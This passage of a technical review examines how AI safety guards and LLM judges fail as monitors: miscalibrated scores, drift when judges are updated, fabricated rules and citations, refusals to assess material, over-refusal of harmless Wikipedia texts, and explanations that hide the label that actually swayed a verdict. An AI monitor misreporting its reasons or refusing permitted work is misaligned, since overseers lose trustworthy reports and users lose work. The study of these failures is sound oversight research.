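| 0.7 to 0.9 | 200 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 700 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.070 |

The last column adds up to 0.095, an ECE of 9.5%. Liu and colleagues treat anything above 10% as poor.

ECE averages over all verdicts, so it can hide large errors in the few that matter. The component in the million-exchange example has a precision of 8.7%. If it gave every flagged exchange a 0.95 probability of harm, and was confident and almost always right about the rest, its ECE would still be below 0.1%. A component that gave every exchange a 0.0001 probability of harm would have a perfect ECE and catch nothing.

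### The threshold that costs imply

Suppose that a false alarm costs a, a miss costs b, and a text is harmful with probability p. Flagging the text costs a(1 − p) on average, and letting it through costs bp. Flagging is therefore the cheaper choice when

a(1 − p) < bp, which is the same as p > a / (a + b).

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.10. This is only true if the score is a real probability. If only 2% of the texts that score 0.10 are harmful, flagging a hundred of them causes 98 false alarms to prevent two misses, which together are as bad as 18 false alarms.

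A developer can avoid this problem by using scores only to rank conversations and setting a threshold that flags a fixed share of a sample, as Cunningham and colleagues did. This is enough for a single check if traffic is stable, but a threshold that flagged 0.1% of last year's traffic may flag a different share of this year's. Calibration matters more when a system combines scores from several components, when low confidence sends a case to a human reviewer, or when the consequences of an error differ between cases. For example, the same biology question might come from a school's homework assistant or a vetted laboratory.

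### When only the base rate changes

The simplest kind of drift happens when harm becomes rarer or more common but nothing else changes. As the equation behind LLaDA-Guard's score shows, the odds that a text is unsafe are the evidence from the text multiplied by the prior odds, π / (1 − π), where π is the base rate. If harmful texts look the way they always did, and so do harmless ones, the evidence stays the same. When the base rate goes from π₀ to π₁, the odds therefore change by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old:

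new odds = old odds × [π₁ / (1 − π₁)] / [π₀ / (1 − π₀)].

If a guard was calibrated when 10% of texts were harmful, a score of 0.80 means the odds are 4 to 1 that a text is harmful. If the base rate falls to 1%, the prior odds go from 1/9 to 1/99, an 11-fold drop. The same score then corresponds to odds of 4/11, or a probability of about 0.27. A developer who wants to flag texts that are more likely harmful than not would have to raise the threshold on the old scores from 0.50 to about 0.92.

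The change is much larger between a benchmark and live traffic. If half the texts in a benchmark are harmful and a guard is calibrated on it, a score of 0.99 corresponds to a 99% probability that a text is harmful. In traffic where one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, the same score corresponds to a probability of about 1%.

Developers can make this correction without retraining, but they need the new base rate, which they often don't know, as Lek and colleagues point out. They can try to estimate it from the share of traffic a component flags. If F is that share, r is the recall and f is the false positive rate, then F = rπ + f(1 − π), so π = (F − f)/(r − f). When harm is rare, though, most flags are false positives. In the example of the million exchanges, underestimating the false positive rate by a hundredth of a percentage point would double the estimated base rate.

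### New text, new policies and new models

The odds formula can't help when the texts themselves change or when the definition of harmful changes. If a gaming forum that banned all posts about cheating decides to allow them for single-player games, two posts that both scored 0.90 may now need different decisions, and no function of the score can separate them. A new chatbot can cause problems even if the policy stays the same, because a guard trained on one model's answers now has to classify another's. The change is more drastic for a probe, since its inputs are the activations of the model it guards.

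In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested nine guards on twelve benchmarks. WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error on prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses, at 11.4%. Several guards gave most of their verdicts with confidence above 90%, more than their accuracy justified.

The researchers also had the guards judge responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and grouped the results by the model that wrote the responses. The first Llama Guard had an ECE of 10.5% on responses from Llama 2 and 49.4% on responses from Solar, another open model. Llama Guard's developers had trained it on responses from Llama models, which may explain part of the gap. Its better calibration on the Llama 2 responses did not mean better detection, because its F1 was lowest on them, at 44.4%.

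On the jailbreak prompts themselves, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 34.9%. An F1 that high means that at most about 13% of the verdicts were wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than that share. If Liu and colleagues calculated both figures as they define them, most of the calibration error must come from correct verdicts that WildGuard gave with low confidence. In that case, a developer who raised the threshold to reduce false alarms would miss many of the jailbreaks that WildGuard catches at 0.5.

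Newer guards are not clearly better calibrated. In Lek and colleagues' tests, average ECEs reached 25.8%, and Llama Guard 4 did worse than Llama Guard 3 (12.7% against 9.5%). The difference was much larger on negative log-likelihood, which averages −log of the probability given to the correct label and so penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Llama Guard 4 scored 1.69 and Llama Guard 3 scored 0.47, which suggests that the newer guard was more often wrong when it was nearly certain.

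The averages also hide large differences between kinds of input. *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested the smallest Qwen3Guard on familiar prompts and responses and found an ECE between 2% and 9%. The paper then tested guards on logs of AI agents at work and on two benchmarks that require the guard to apply a policy supplied with the text.

| Guard | What its developers trained it to judge | ECE on agent logs | ECE on PolicyGuardBench | ECE on DynaBench |
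|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Prompts and responses | 49.2% | 41.4% | 39.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Prompts and responses | 38.9% | 32.3% | 41.3% |
| AgentDoG 4B | Agent logs | 33.6% | 46.3% | 44.7% |
| PolicyGuard 4B | Policy violations | 45.0% | 15.2% | 8.2% |

Qwen3Guard's F1 on the agent logs was only 9.8%. It missed almost all the harmful cases, and its confidence scores were little help in detecting this. Even AgentDoG, which had the best F1 on the agent logs, was badly calibrated there.

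An ECE also depends on how the tester sets up the guard. Pham and colleagues report an ECE of 4.5% for the small Qwen3Guard on the OpenAI Moderation benchmark, while Lek and colleagues report 28.8% for the same guard and benchmark. Lek and colleagues ran the guard in its strict mode, which treats "controversial" texts as unsafe, and this may account for much of the gap. A published ECE is therefore a poor guide for a developer who uses other settings.

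### Three places to look for a confidence

A developer can get a confidence score from a classification head, from the probability of a verdict token, or from a number that a language model states when asked how sure it is. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that the last two are not interchangeable, because a model can be well calibrated on one and poorly calibrated on the other.

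Classification heads have produced well-calibrated scores, though mostly on familiar kinds of text. Kasa and colleagues found that, on a dataset of film reviews, an encoder with a head was well calibrated at every training-set size, while a masked language model needed a lot of data to match it. With few labelled examples, a left-to-right model that scored the text given the label was better calibrated on seven of nine datasets than one that predicted the label at the end. In their set-up, the diffusion model returned labels without probabilities, so they could not assess its calibration. Larger networks were no better calibrated than smaller ones, and sometimes worse.

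*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) compares a small head on a pretrained model that reads text and images with a guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The small head had an expected calibration error of 4.3%. The reasoning guard gave verdict-token scores that were practically 0 or 1 in 99.8% of cases, and it kept about a tenth of its recall when false positives were limited to 1%.

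Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) show in *Reasoning's Razor* how written reasoning can make a model's scores misleading. They interrupted language models after each token of reasoning and measured the probability of "unsafe". For one harmless text, it rose from 9% at the start to 99% by the end. It also climbed steadily on average in the cases that ended as false alarms. This is probably because a verdict written after an argument mostly reflects the argument's conclusion. Its probability measures how well the verdict follows from the reasoning, and is little indication of whether the reasoning is right.

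The same study compared verdict-token probabilities with stated confidence, using QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. The figures are the model's average recall on nine safety datasets with at most 1% false positives.

| Source of the confidence | Without reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the verdict token | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Confidence stated as a number from 0 to 100 | 10.0% | 15.5% |

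Without reasoning, stated confidence gave a recall of zero on five of the nine datasets, including XSTest, where the token probability gave 94.9%. Yet the two scores ranked texts similarly, with an average rank correlation above 0.8. Stated confidence lacks fine gradations. Suppose the model gives 3% of harmless texts a stated confidence of 100% that they are unsafe. Then every threshold flags either at least 3% of harmless texts or nothing, so a developer who can accept flagging only 1% has to flag nothing, which means a recall of zero.

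*Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites earlier work by Xiong and colleagues, who found that models' stated confidence lies mostly between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. Training models to follow instructions and please human raters pushes these numbers further towards certainty, according to *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026).

Not all the evidence favors token probabilities. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) describes studies that reach opposite conclusions about which source is better calibrated, and shows that the result can depend on the method of measurement, even for the same answers. But a gate or monitor that must keep false alarms very rare needs a score that can distinguish among its most suspicious cases, and token probabilities look clearly better for this. Developers can't always get these probabilities. Pham and colleagues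 could not calculate an ECE for GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the companies' interfaces did not supply them.

### When the judge itself changes

A classifier with fixed weights always gives the same text the same score, so its calibration drifts only when its inputs or the policy change. An LLM judge can also start scoring the same text differently if someone edits its instructions or the company hosting the model replaces it.

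Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had older and newer versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals with the same prompt. They describe a judge's score as

s = g(w · z + b).

Here z stands for the judge's assessments of a proposal on criteria such as soundness and novelty, w for the weight of each criterion, b for overall leniency, and g for the step that turns the total into a score. If an update changes only b, every proposal's score moves in the same direction, and a simple correction restores the old scale. If it changes w, some proposals swap ranks, and no correction based on the score alone can restore their original order. If g becomes flat, different proposals get the same score.

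Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations, mostly because of a change in b. More alarmingly, Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score. Its comments were still specific to each proposal, and the number of defects it listed still distinguished sound proposals from flawed ones, so someone who read only the comments would have noticed nothing wrong. Rewording the prompt restored some of the variation in its scores, and on code reviews its scores still separated good work from bad. None of this involved safety judgments, but a monitor that raises an alarm when a judge's score crosses a threshold would be vulnerable to the same failure.

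Updating an LLM judge can change how strictly it grades, but not in a consistent direction. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version changes in hosted models that graded essays. Severity shifted in all five, and agreement with human graders demonstrably changed in four. Agreement rose when Claude Sonnet went from version 4 to 4.5, then fell by more with version 4.6.

When the average score of live traffic moves, a developer can't tell from that alone whether the traffic or the judge has changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a fixed set of "anchor" texts with human labels, which the current judge rescores at regular intervals. Because the anchors stay the same, if the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels changes, the judge must have changed.

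The anchors need a statistical test that stays valid under constant checking. In Li's experiments, a conventional test at the 5% level, repeated after each new observation, raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed. Li's test works like a series of bets that the judge has changed. It starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each anchor by a factor that averages 1 if the judge is the same as before. The chance that such a stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often anyone looks. (Li runs several of these bets at once and raises the bar accordingly.)

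The test detected an unannounced switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs. A stricter scoring prompt also triggered the alarm for worse products, but the test correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs. These experiments concerned the quality of chatbot answers, but the method would also apply to a safety judge that returns a score. Anchor texts never change, so they can't reveal that a judge misreads new slang or a new kind of agent log.

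### Repairs

The most common fix, temperature scaling, divides a guard's raw numbers by a constant T before turning them into a probability. For a verdict-token guard with raw numbers u for "unsafe" and s for "safe", the new score is σ((u − s)/T). If u − s is 4, the score is 0.98 with T = 1 and 0.88 with T = 2. Developers choose the T whose scores best fit a set of labelled examples.

A temperature T above 1 moves all scores towards 0.5, but none of them crosses 0.5 or changes rank. This makes the method safe, but it also leaves the recall at a given false positive rate unchanged, so it can't separate a reasoning guard's mistakes from its correct verdicts when the guard is equally confident in both. It can't correct for a new base rate either, because that requires adding a constant to the log odds (−2.4 in the example with the score of 0.80), while temperature only multiplies them.

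Temperature scaling also depends on suitable examples. It reduced the ECE of Na's classifier from 4.3% to 1.5%. Liu and colleagues chose each guard's temperature on XSTest and applied it to other benchmarks, as a developer without labelled traffic might have to. WildGuard's average ECE on prompts fell only from 14.4% to 14.0%, and MD-Judge's on responses rose from 11.4% to 14.5%.

Contextual calibration needs no labelled examples. The developer gives the guard an input with no content, such as a single space, and treats any preference for one label as bias. For each new text, the method divides each label's probability by the probability that label received for the space, then rescales the results to add up to one. The first Llama Guard rated a space 75.5% likely to be safe. A text that it rated 40% likely to be unsafe would go up to 67% after calibration, because 0.40/0.245 is about twice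 0.60/0.755.

This method can fail because a blank message really is harmless, so a guard that calls it safe isn't necessarily biased. WildGuard rated a space 99.5% safe, so the method multiplied the odds of "unsafe" by 199 for every text. WildGuard's average expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts rose from 14.4% to 24.1%, and MD-Judge's on responses rose from 11.4% to 33.3%. The method lowered the error of most other guards on prompts, but usually by less than three points.

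A variant called batch calibration replaces the blank input with the guard's average verdict on a batch of unlabelled texts. That amounts to assuming the batch is split fairly evenly between safe and unsafe texts. On a benchmark of harmful requests, it raised WildGuard's ECE from 6.3% to 30.6%. The assumption would be wrong in the other direction in live traffic, where almost everything is harmless.

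Developers who can retrain a guard have more options. Pham and colleagues had a language model rewrite 1,000 labelled cases in other forms, including conversations and agent logs. During training, they compared the guard's confidence on one version of a case with the average probability it gave the correct label on the other versions. If the guard was 98% confident about a prompt but gave the correct label an average probability of only 60% on the other versions, the loss penalized the excess. It penalized overconfidence more than underconfidence. The resulting guard, UniGuard, had an average expected calibration error of 7.9% on the agent logs and the two policy benchmarks, compared with 30.0% for the same guard trained without the penalty. Using temperature scaling instead of the penalty gave 18.5%, and using contextual calibration gave 15.3%.

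The training hardly changed UniGuard's ECE on ordinary prompts and responses. But the recast cases were synthetic, and Pham and colleagues do not claim that the benefit extends to kinds of harm or tools missing from the training data. Retraining also doesn't guarantee good calibration. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that training for robustness to changes of wording cut the ECE of Llama Guard models by 35% to 40% on one benchmark, but the error remained above 20%.

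The most direct fix is to label a sample of current traffic and replace each score with the frequency of harm observed at that score. This accounts for a new base rate, and it corrects the average meaning of each score even when the texts have changed. But it can't restore a lost ranking. When Zhang and Yang fitted the best single conversion from old scores to new ones, it explained less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores had changed. If the ranking is lost, the developer has to retrain the guard or improve the judge's prompt, then score the cases again.

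Where harm is rare, people also have to label many exchanges to find a few harmful ones. At a base rate of one in 10,000, a random sample of 10,000 exchanges contains about one that is harmful. It makes more sense to label separate samples from different score ranges. If people check 200 exchanges that scored above 0.90 and find 80 harmful, the true share in that range is 40%, give or take about seven percentage points. Low scores are harder to check. If people read 1,000 low-scoring exchanges and find nothing harmful, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 misses in a million such exchanges.

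## Errors that only a text generator can make

A developer with labelled examples can correct a badly calibrated guard by rescaling its scores, but rescaling can't repair a false sentence from a text generator. *FECT* (2025), a study of automated analysis of call-centre conversations, describes a typical case. When asked why a customer had called, a language model answered that the call was about the management system, although the transcript contained only a voicemail. A classifier with a fixed list of topics could have picked the wrong topic, but it could not have produced one that wasn't on the list.

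Researchers usually call such fabrications hallucinations. One line of theory derives a minimum hallucination rate from the error rate of a classifier.

### Every language model is also a classifier

A language model assigns a probability to any text, so anyone can use it to classify texts as valid or erroneous: a text counts as valid if its probability exceeds a threshold. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, imagine testing this classifier on a mixture. Half the mixture consists of valid texts, drawn from the same distribution as the training data, and the other half of plausible errors picked at random. They prove that

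generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − |V| / |E| − δ.

The generation error is the share of the model's output that is erroneous, and the classification error is the share of the mixture that the classifier gets wrong. |V| is the number of valid texts, and |E| is the number of plausible erroneous ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and their total probability in the training distribution. This kind of calibration concerns the probabilities of whole texts, unlike the calibration of a guard's score, so a guard with well-calibrated "unsafe" scores could still have a large δ.

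In the proof, the threshold is 1/|E|, and the classifier can make two kinds of mistake. The first is accepting an error. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the mixture, so accepting one adds that much to the classification error. The model writes an accepted error with a probability above 1/|E|, which adds more than twice as much to the generation error.

The second mistake is to reject a valid text because its probability is too low. Let B be the total probability of such texts in the training distribution. Valid texts are half of the mixture, so these mistakes add B/2 to the classification error, or B to twice the error. The model writes low-probability texts at a rate of at least B − δ. Valid texts account for at most |V|/|E| of that rate, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest, at least B − δ − |V|/|E|, are errors. Adding the two cases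 gives the bound.

### A birthday that appears once

Suppose a model has never seen a certain person's birthday, and its training texts always answer such questions with a date. The best it can do is give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. Since 364 dates are wrong, the threshold is 1/364, and the classifier rejects every date, including the right one. It therefore classifies all the errors in the mixture correctly and all the valid examples incorrectly, so its classification error is 1/2. There are two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio term is 2/364. No text exceeds the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is 1 − 0.0055, or 99.5%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

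The model could avoid all these errors by always answering "I don't know". But the training texts in this example never give that answer, so δ would be 1 and the bound would drop below zero. The bound therefore allows a poorly calibrated model to make no errors. Ordinary pretraining discourages such poor calibration. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the training loss with respect to scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down, so when δ is large, rescaling them is an easy way to reduce the loss.

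The same argument gives a rule for facts that follow no pattern. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once to estimate the chance that the next fact will be one the training data lacked. If a fifth of the birthdays in the data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The full theorem subtracts δ, the small ratio term and a margin for sampling, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of examples. The margin is 12 percentage points with a million examples and 1.5 with a hundred million, which would leave a minimum error rate of about 18% for birthdays. Country capitals appear many times in the data, and models rarely get them wrong.

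### From birthdays to verdicts

A guard that answers "safe" or "unsafe" has one valid and one erroneous answer for each case, so the ratio term is 1. Even a coin toss has a classification error of only 1/2, and twice that minus 1 is zero, so the bound provides no information.

Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for questions with exactly one right answer among C choices. For at least one threshold,

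generation error ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × classification error.

With two choices the factor is 1, so generating a one-word verdict adds no difficulty beyond that of classifying the case. With Qwen3Guard's three verdicts the factor is 4/3, and with many choices it approaches 2.

Explanations can be wrong in many more ways. Suppose a report contains five details, each with one right value and 99 plausible wrong ones. Only one of the ten billion possible combinations is right. Differences in wording multiply the numbers of right and wrong reports about equally, so the ratio term stays close to zero and the bound can be informative.

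The minimum rate of generation errors depends on the classification error. If the judge can see the exchange, it has the information to tell a real quotation from a false one, and the minimum may be close to zero. Questions about what a user intended, what happened before the log began, or what a policy contains when nobody supplied it are more like asking for a birthday the model has never seen. A developer who asks for a full explanation will often be asking for such details.

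### Why later training doesn't remove the problem

The bound covers base models, which have only been through pretraining. Developers train judges further before using them, and fabrication is not inevitable after that training. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system could avoid fabricating entirely by answering only what it can find in a database or work out with a calculator, and saying "I don't know" to everything else.

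Facts that appear only once in training data don't account for every fabrication either. Authors publicize their papers, so most titles appear there many times. Yet *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), which checked references in four large research repositories, gives what it calls a conservative estimate of more than 146,932 invented references in 2025. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues suggest in a revised version of their work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), that the network itself may cause such errors, because it stores titles less reliably than a database would.

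"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also describes a second cause, unrelated to pretraining. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the 2025 paper gave no credit for abstaining. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini even though it got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

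Safety benchmarks that accept only "safe" or "unsafe" as an answer create the same incentive to guess, since a model acting as judge gets no credit for reporting that the evidence is insufficient.

### Invented evidence and invented rules

The fabrications that matter most in oversight concern what happened and what the rules are. Legal writing is a useful comparison, because a judgment has to connect facts to numbered provisions. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) describes language models taking the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, with access to many precedents that human candidates did not have. The models rarely made up the facts of the case. But they often cited statutes that don't exist, or applied real ones to points where they were irrelevant, and every model scored zero for its use of legal provisions. (A language model, GPT-4o,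 awarded these marks, so they deserve some caution.)

A model can also cite a content policy that the text doesn't violate. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) sorted the reasons that models gave for refusing to process texts, most of which came from Wikipedia. Refusals that cited content policy rose markedly with GPT-5. OpenAI's policies cover hate speech, illicit activity, private data, self-harm and sexual material, and encyclopedia articles seldom violate them. Many of the stated reasons were therefore probably wrong, although the model may also have applied a real rule too broadly.

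A judge can also cite real rules selectively. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, gave models the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky, split into 177 rules, and asked for a short justification with excerpts from the policy. Two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, together cited only 60% of the rules. Some of the other 40% may not have applied to any of the 1,000 test posts. But *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) reviews experiments in which judges followed their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in their instructions, and Neumann and Turk (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, argue that a policy placed in a prompt never fully controls what a model does. A citation is therefore weak evidence that the judge applied the rule as written.

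### Reasons that did not produce the verdict

A text generator can give a true reason for its verdict even if that reason played no part in the decision. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what determined the verdict. They can't observe faithfulness directly, so they alter an irrelevant detail in the input and check whether the verdict is different and whether the explanation mentions the change.

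Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, had six models choose the better of two texts and give a brief reason. They gave each text a made-up label, such as "new (2025)" or "old (1950)", and then swapped the labels. The table shows the results for 100 pairs of creative texts. The shift is how much the swap changed the rate at which the judge chose the first text.

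| Judge | Shift towards the "new" text | Reasons that mention the date |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 points | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 points | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 points | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 16 points | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 points | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 points | 1% |

When the models judged factual answers instead of stories, the date appeared in 46% of Gemma's reasons and 57% of Qwen's, but their verdicts still shifted by 37 and 32 points. The stories are a cleaner test, because a date is arguably a fair clue to whether a factual answer is accurate. All six judges are now old, and newer ones may be less sensitive to such labels, but the logs that a safety monitor reads are full of dates, names and account details that could have the same effect.

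This is shortcut learning again, but harder to notice because the judge attributes its skewed verdict to something other than the shortcut. A classifier that relies on a date returns a skewed score with no explanation. *The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier study with the same design, reports that the stated reasons were qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness.

Two better-known biases depend on how a developer uses the judge. Marioriyad and colleagues review studies from 2023 and 2024 which found that judges prefer whichever text comes first (position bias), longer texts, and texts they wrote themselves (self-preference). Position bias arises when a judge compares two texts, which few safety components do. Self-preference is a greater worry, since a company may well use one of its own models to monitor another. However, in experiments by Marioriyad and colleagues and in *The Silent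 Judge*, judges favoured texts labelled "human" over texts labelled "LLM". If both results hold, a judge favours its own style of writing rather than texts it believes a machine wrote, and removing the author's name from a log would not prevent self-preference.

A judge's explanation can also change when its verdict does not. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had judges compare a summary written by a language model with one that a simpler program had extracted from the source. The summaries appeared with no labels, correct labels, swapped labels or meaningless badges. To study the explanations separately, they looked at cases in which swapping the labels left the verdict unchanged, and measured how far the wording of the explanation had shifted towards the false label. The wording shifted substantially under both the false labels and the badges.

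The main objection to this research is that a short explanation has to leave things out. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's written reasoning can be faithful even when it doesn't mention a hint that affected the answer. Counting mentions of hints is also error-prone. One model the study used to count them agreed with human annotators in 80% of cases, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real. The objection is convincing when a cue is a small influence among many, but much less so for a label that shifts the choice by 71 points and never appears in the reasons.

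A judge's verdict may not follow from the evidence it lists, even when the list is complete. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examines judges that decide for one side even though they may answer that the evidence points both ways. When the researchers made the judges first list the evidence for and against a claim, most of these one-sided verdicts came after the judge had written down the counterevidence itself.

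### Verdicts that vary, can't be read or never arrive

Most language models choose each word partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. If a judge makes up a detail, that detail will probably also vary from run to run, because nothing in the evidence determines what it should be.

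Short verdicts are much more stable. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) had general-purpose models choose between flagging and not flagging, and always took the most probable option. The standard deviation of the error rates over three runs was at most 1.2 percentage points. The fixed format also produced output that a program couldn't read in only 2 of 8,388 cases. When a judge has more freedom, developers have to plan for unreadable or invalid output. The system in *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) repeated a request up to five times if GPT-4o answered outside the permitted categories.

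In that study, the model first chosen as a judge produced no assessments. Lipphardt and colleagues had collected responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash and ChatGPT to 100 sensitive statements and questions, on subjects such as hate speech, religion and crime. They wanted Gemini 2.5 Flash to assess how heavily each response had been moderated, but Google's interface blocked every attempt on safety grounds, so they used Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

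An LLM judge can refuse to give a verdict, whereas a conventional classifier always returns a score. The judge probably refuses most often when the material is most alarming. If the surrounding software treats a missing verdict as "safe", the system will miss the cases it exists to catch. Treating it as "unsafe" avoids that, but causes false alarms when the judge refuses harmless material.

### Checking claims against the source

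Invented quotations are the easiest fabrications to catch. A program can search the log for the quoted words, or look up the number of a cited rule, and reject a judgment that fails the check, all without a second model. But the program can't tell whether a genuine quotation supports the conclusion. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* notes that misrepresentations of real sources are much harder to detect than references that don't exist.

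To check meaning, developers need a component that compares each claim with the evidence. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) measured how much such a check depends on what the component can read. A language model that was given only the text under review did little better than chance, with an average accuracy on sound and faulty texts of 56.5%. Adding a reference text did not help (55.2%), but adding the material the text was written from raised the share of errors it caught by 32 percentage points.

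A small entailment model, a classifier that only determines whether a statement follows from a given text, did as well as the language model. With each claim linked to its evidence, it found 92.7% of the errors, compared with 91.5% for the language model, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. It may therefore be sensible to have a generator write reports and a classifier check them.

Tapwal and colleagues tried to prevent unfaithful reasons by having the judge write notes on each criterion, with the passages it relies on, before it scores the summaries. The judge can't edit the notes afterwards and scores from them alone. This made both verdicts and explanations markedly less sensitive to the labels than asking for a verdict directly. *Cherry-pick Override* suggests a limit to this method, since a judge can write down the right evidence and then decide against it.

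A fixed output format does not prevent these errors. Marioriyad and colleagues required their judges to return a strictly formatted record with one field for the choice and one for the reason, and the reasons still left out the labels.

### Permission to abstain, and asking twice

If models fabricate partly because grading rewards guesses, a judge's instructions could state a different scoring rule. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and abstaining earns nothing. Answering then raises the judge's expected score only if its probability of being right exceeds L/(1 + L). If L is 9, the judge should answer only if it is more than 90% likely to be right.

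Kalai and colleagues added such instructions to the SimpleQA questions. Four leading models of late 2025 abstained more often as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered. *Cherry-pick Override* likewise found that judges used neutral verdicts too rarely. Instead of relying on the model to abstain, developers can send its least confident verdicts to people. In Hu's tests, holding back the least confident half lowered every model's error rate on the rest, though by very different amounts.

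Repeated sampling can detect fabricated details because they vary between answers. Kalai and colleagues had each model answer every question twice and then judge whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the system returned the first answer; otherwise, it abstained. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the researchers' published average scores.

| Model | Right, one answer | Wrong, one answer | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
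|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

For GPT-5, the check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers and one seventh of the right ones. That would be worthwhile for a monitor whose reports go to a person, since a missing detail does less harm there than a false one. But the check takes three model calls instead of one, which would be hard to justify for a gate that handles every message.

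Running a judge twice doesn't reveal errors that it makes every time. A judge that favors recent texts will favor them in both runs, so a developer has to swap or remove the label that marks a text as recent to detect the bias. A second judge from another company is a better check, but not an independent one. When Lipphardt and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 judge whether pairs of Gemini's responses conveyed similar information, the two judges agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.85 (kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement). Each judge's kappa with the human annotators was only 0.30.

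### What a reviewer can check

The argument for written judgments is that a person can check them, while a bare score gives a reviewer nothing to examine. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam answer that received 1 point from one human examiner, 7 from another, and 5.5 from Claude Opus 4.6. In their comments, the first examiner and Claude both objected that the candidate had not cited Section 1023/1, the decisive provision, while the second examiner considered it implicit. The comments show that nobody had misread the answer, which the scores alone could not rule out. Anyone can confirm from the answer that the citation is missing, and the remaining disagreement is about how many points to deduct for it.

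The reasons models give can also help reveal a problem in the policy. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 tended to cite similar rules when they agreed about a Bluesky post and different rules when they disagreed. If Gemma labelled a post rude and Qwen labelled it safe, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness and Qwen more often cited the exceptions. A policy team could use that difference to clarify where the exceptions begin. With only two conflicting scores, the team would have learned only that the post was difficult to classify.

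Neither use requires the model's stated reason to be faithful. A reviewer can check whether a post breaks the cited rule by comparing the two, whatever caused the model to cite that rule. For single cases, this is a strong reply to the research on unfaithful explanations, and it matters where the law entitles users to a reason.

Reading a judge's individual explanations doesn't reveal bias across many cases. A judge could give a true and sufficient reason every time and still apply the rules more strictly to one group of users. To find such a pattern, a developer has to compare error rates between groups or change one detail and run the judge again, and both methods work equally well on a classifier. A classifier's score can also be partly explained by hiding one word at a time to see which words it depends on, as Lek and colleagues did with LLaDA-Guard.

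Written reasons are also useful only if someone checks them and developers evaluate judges on them. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) describes a test that scores judges' findings by the reasons they give, because in its task a judge can easily flag the right document for the wrong reason. Most safety benchmarks score only the label. Checking reasons takes time, and when harm is rare, most of that time goes to false alarms. A reviewer can confirm a quotation in seconds, but checking a claim about what a user intended may take as long as judging the case from scratch.

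## What content moderation shows

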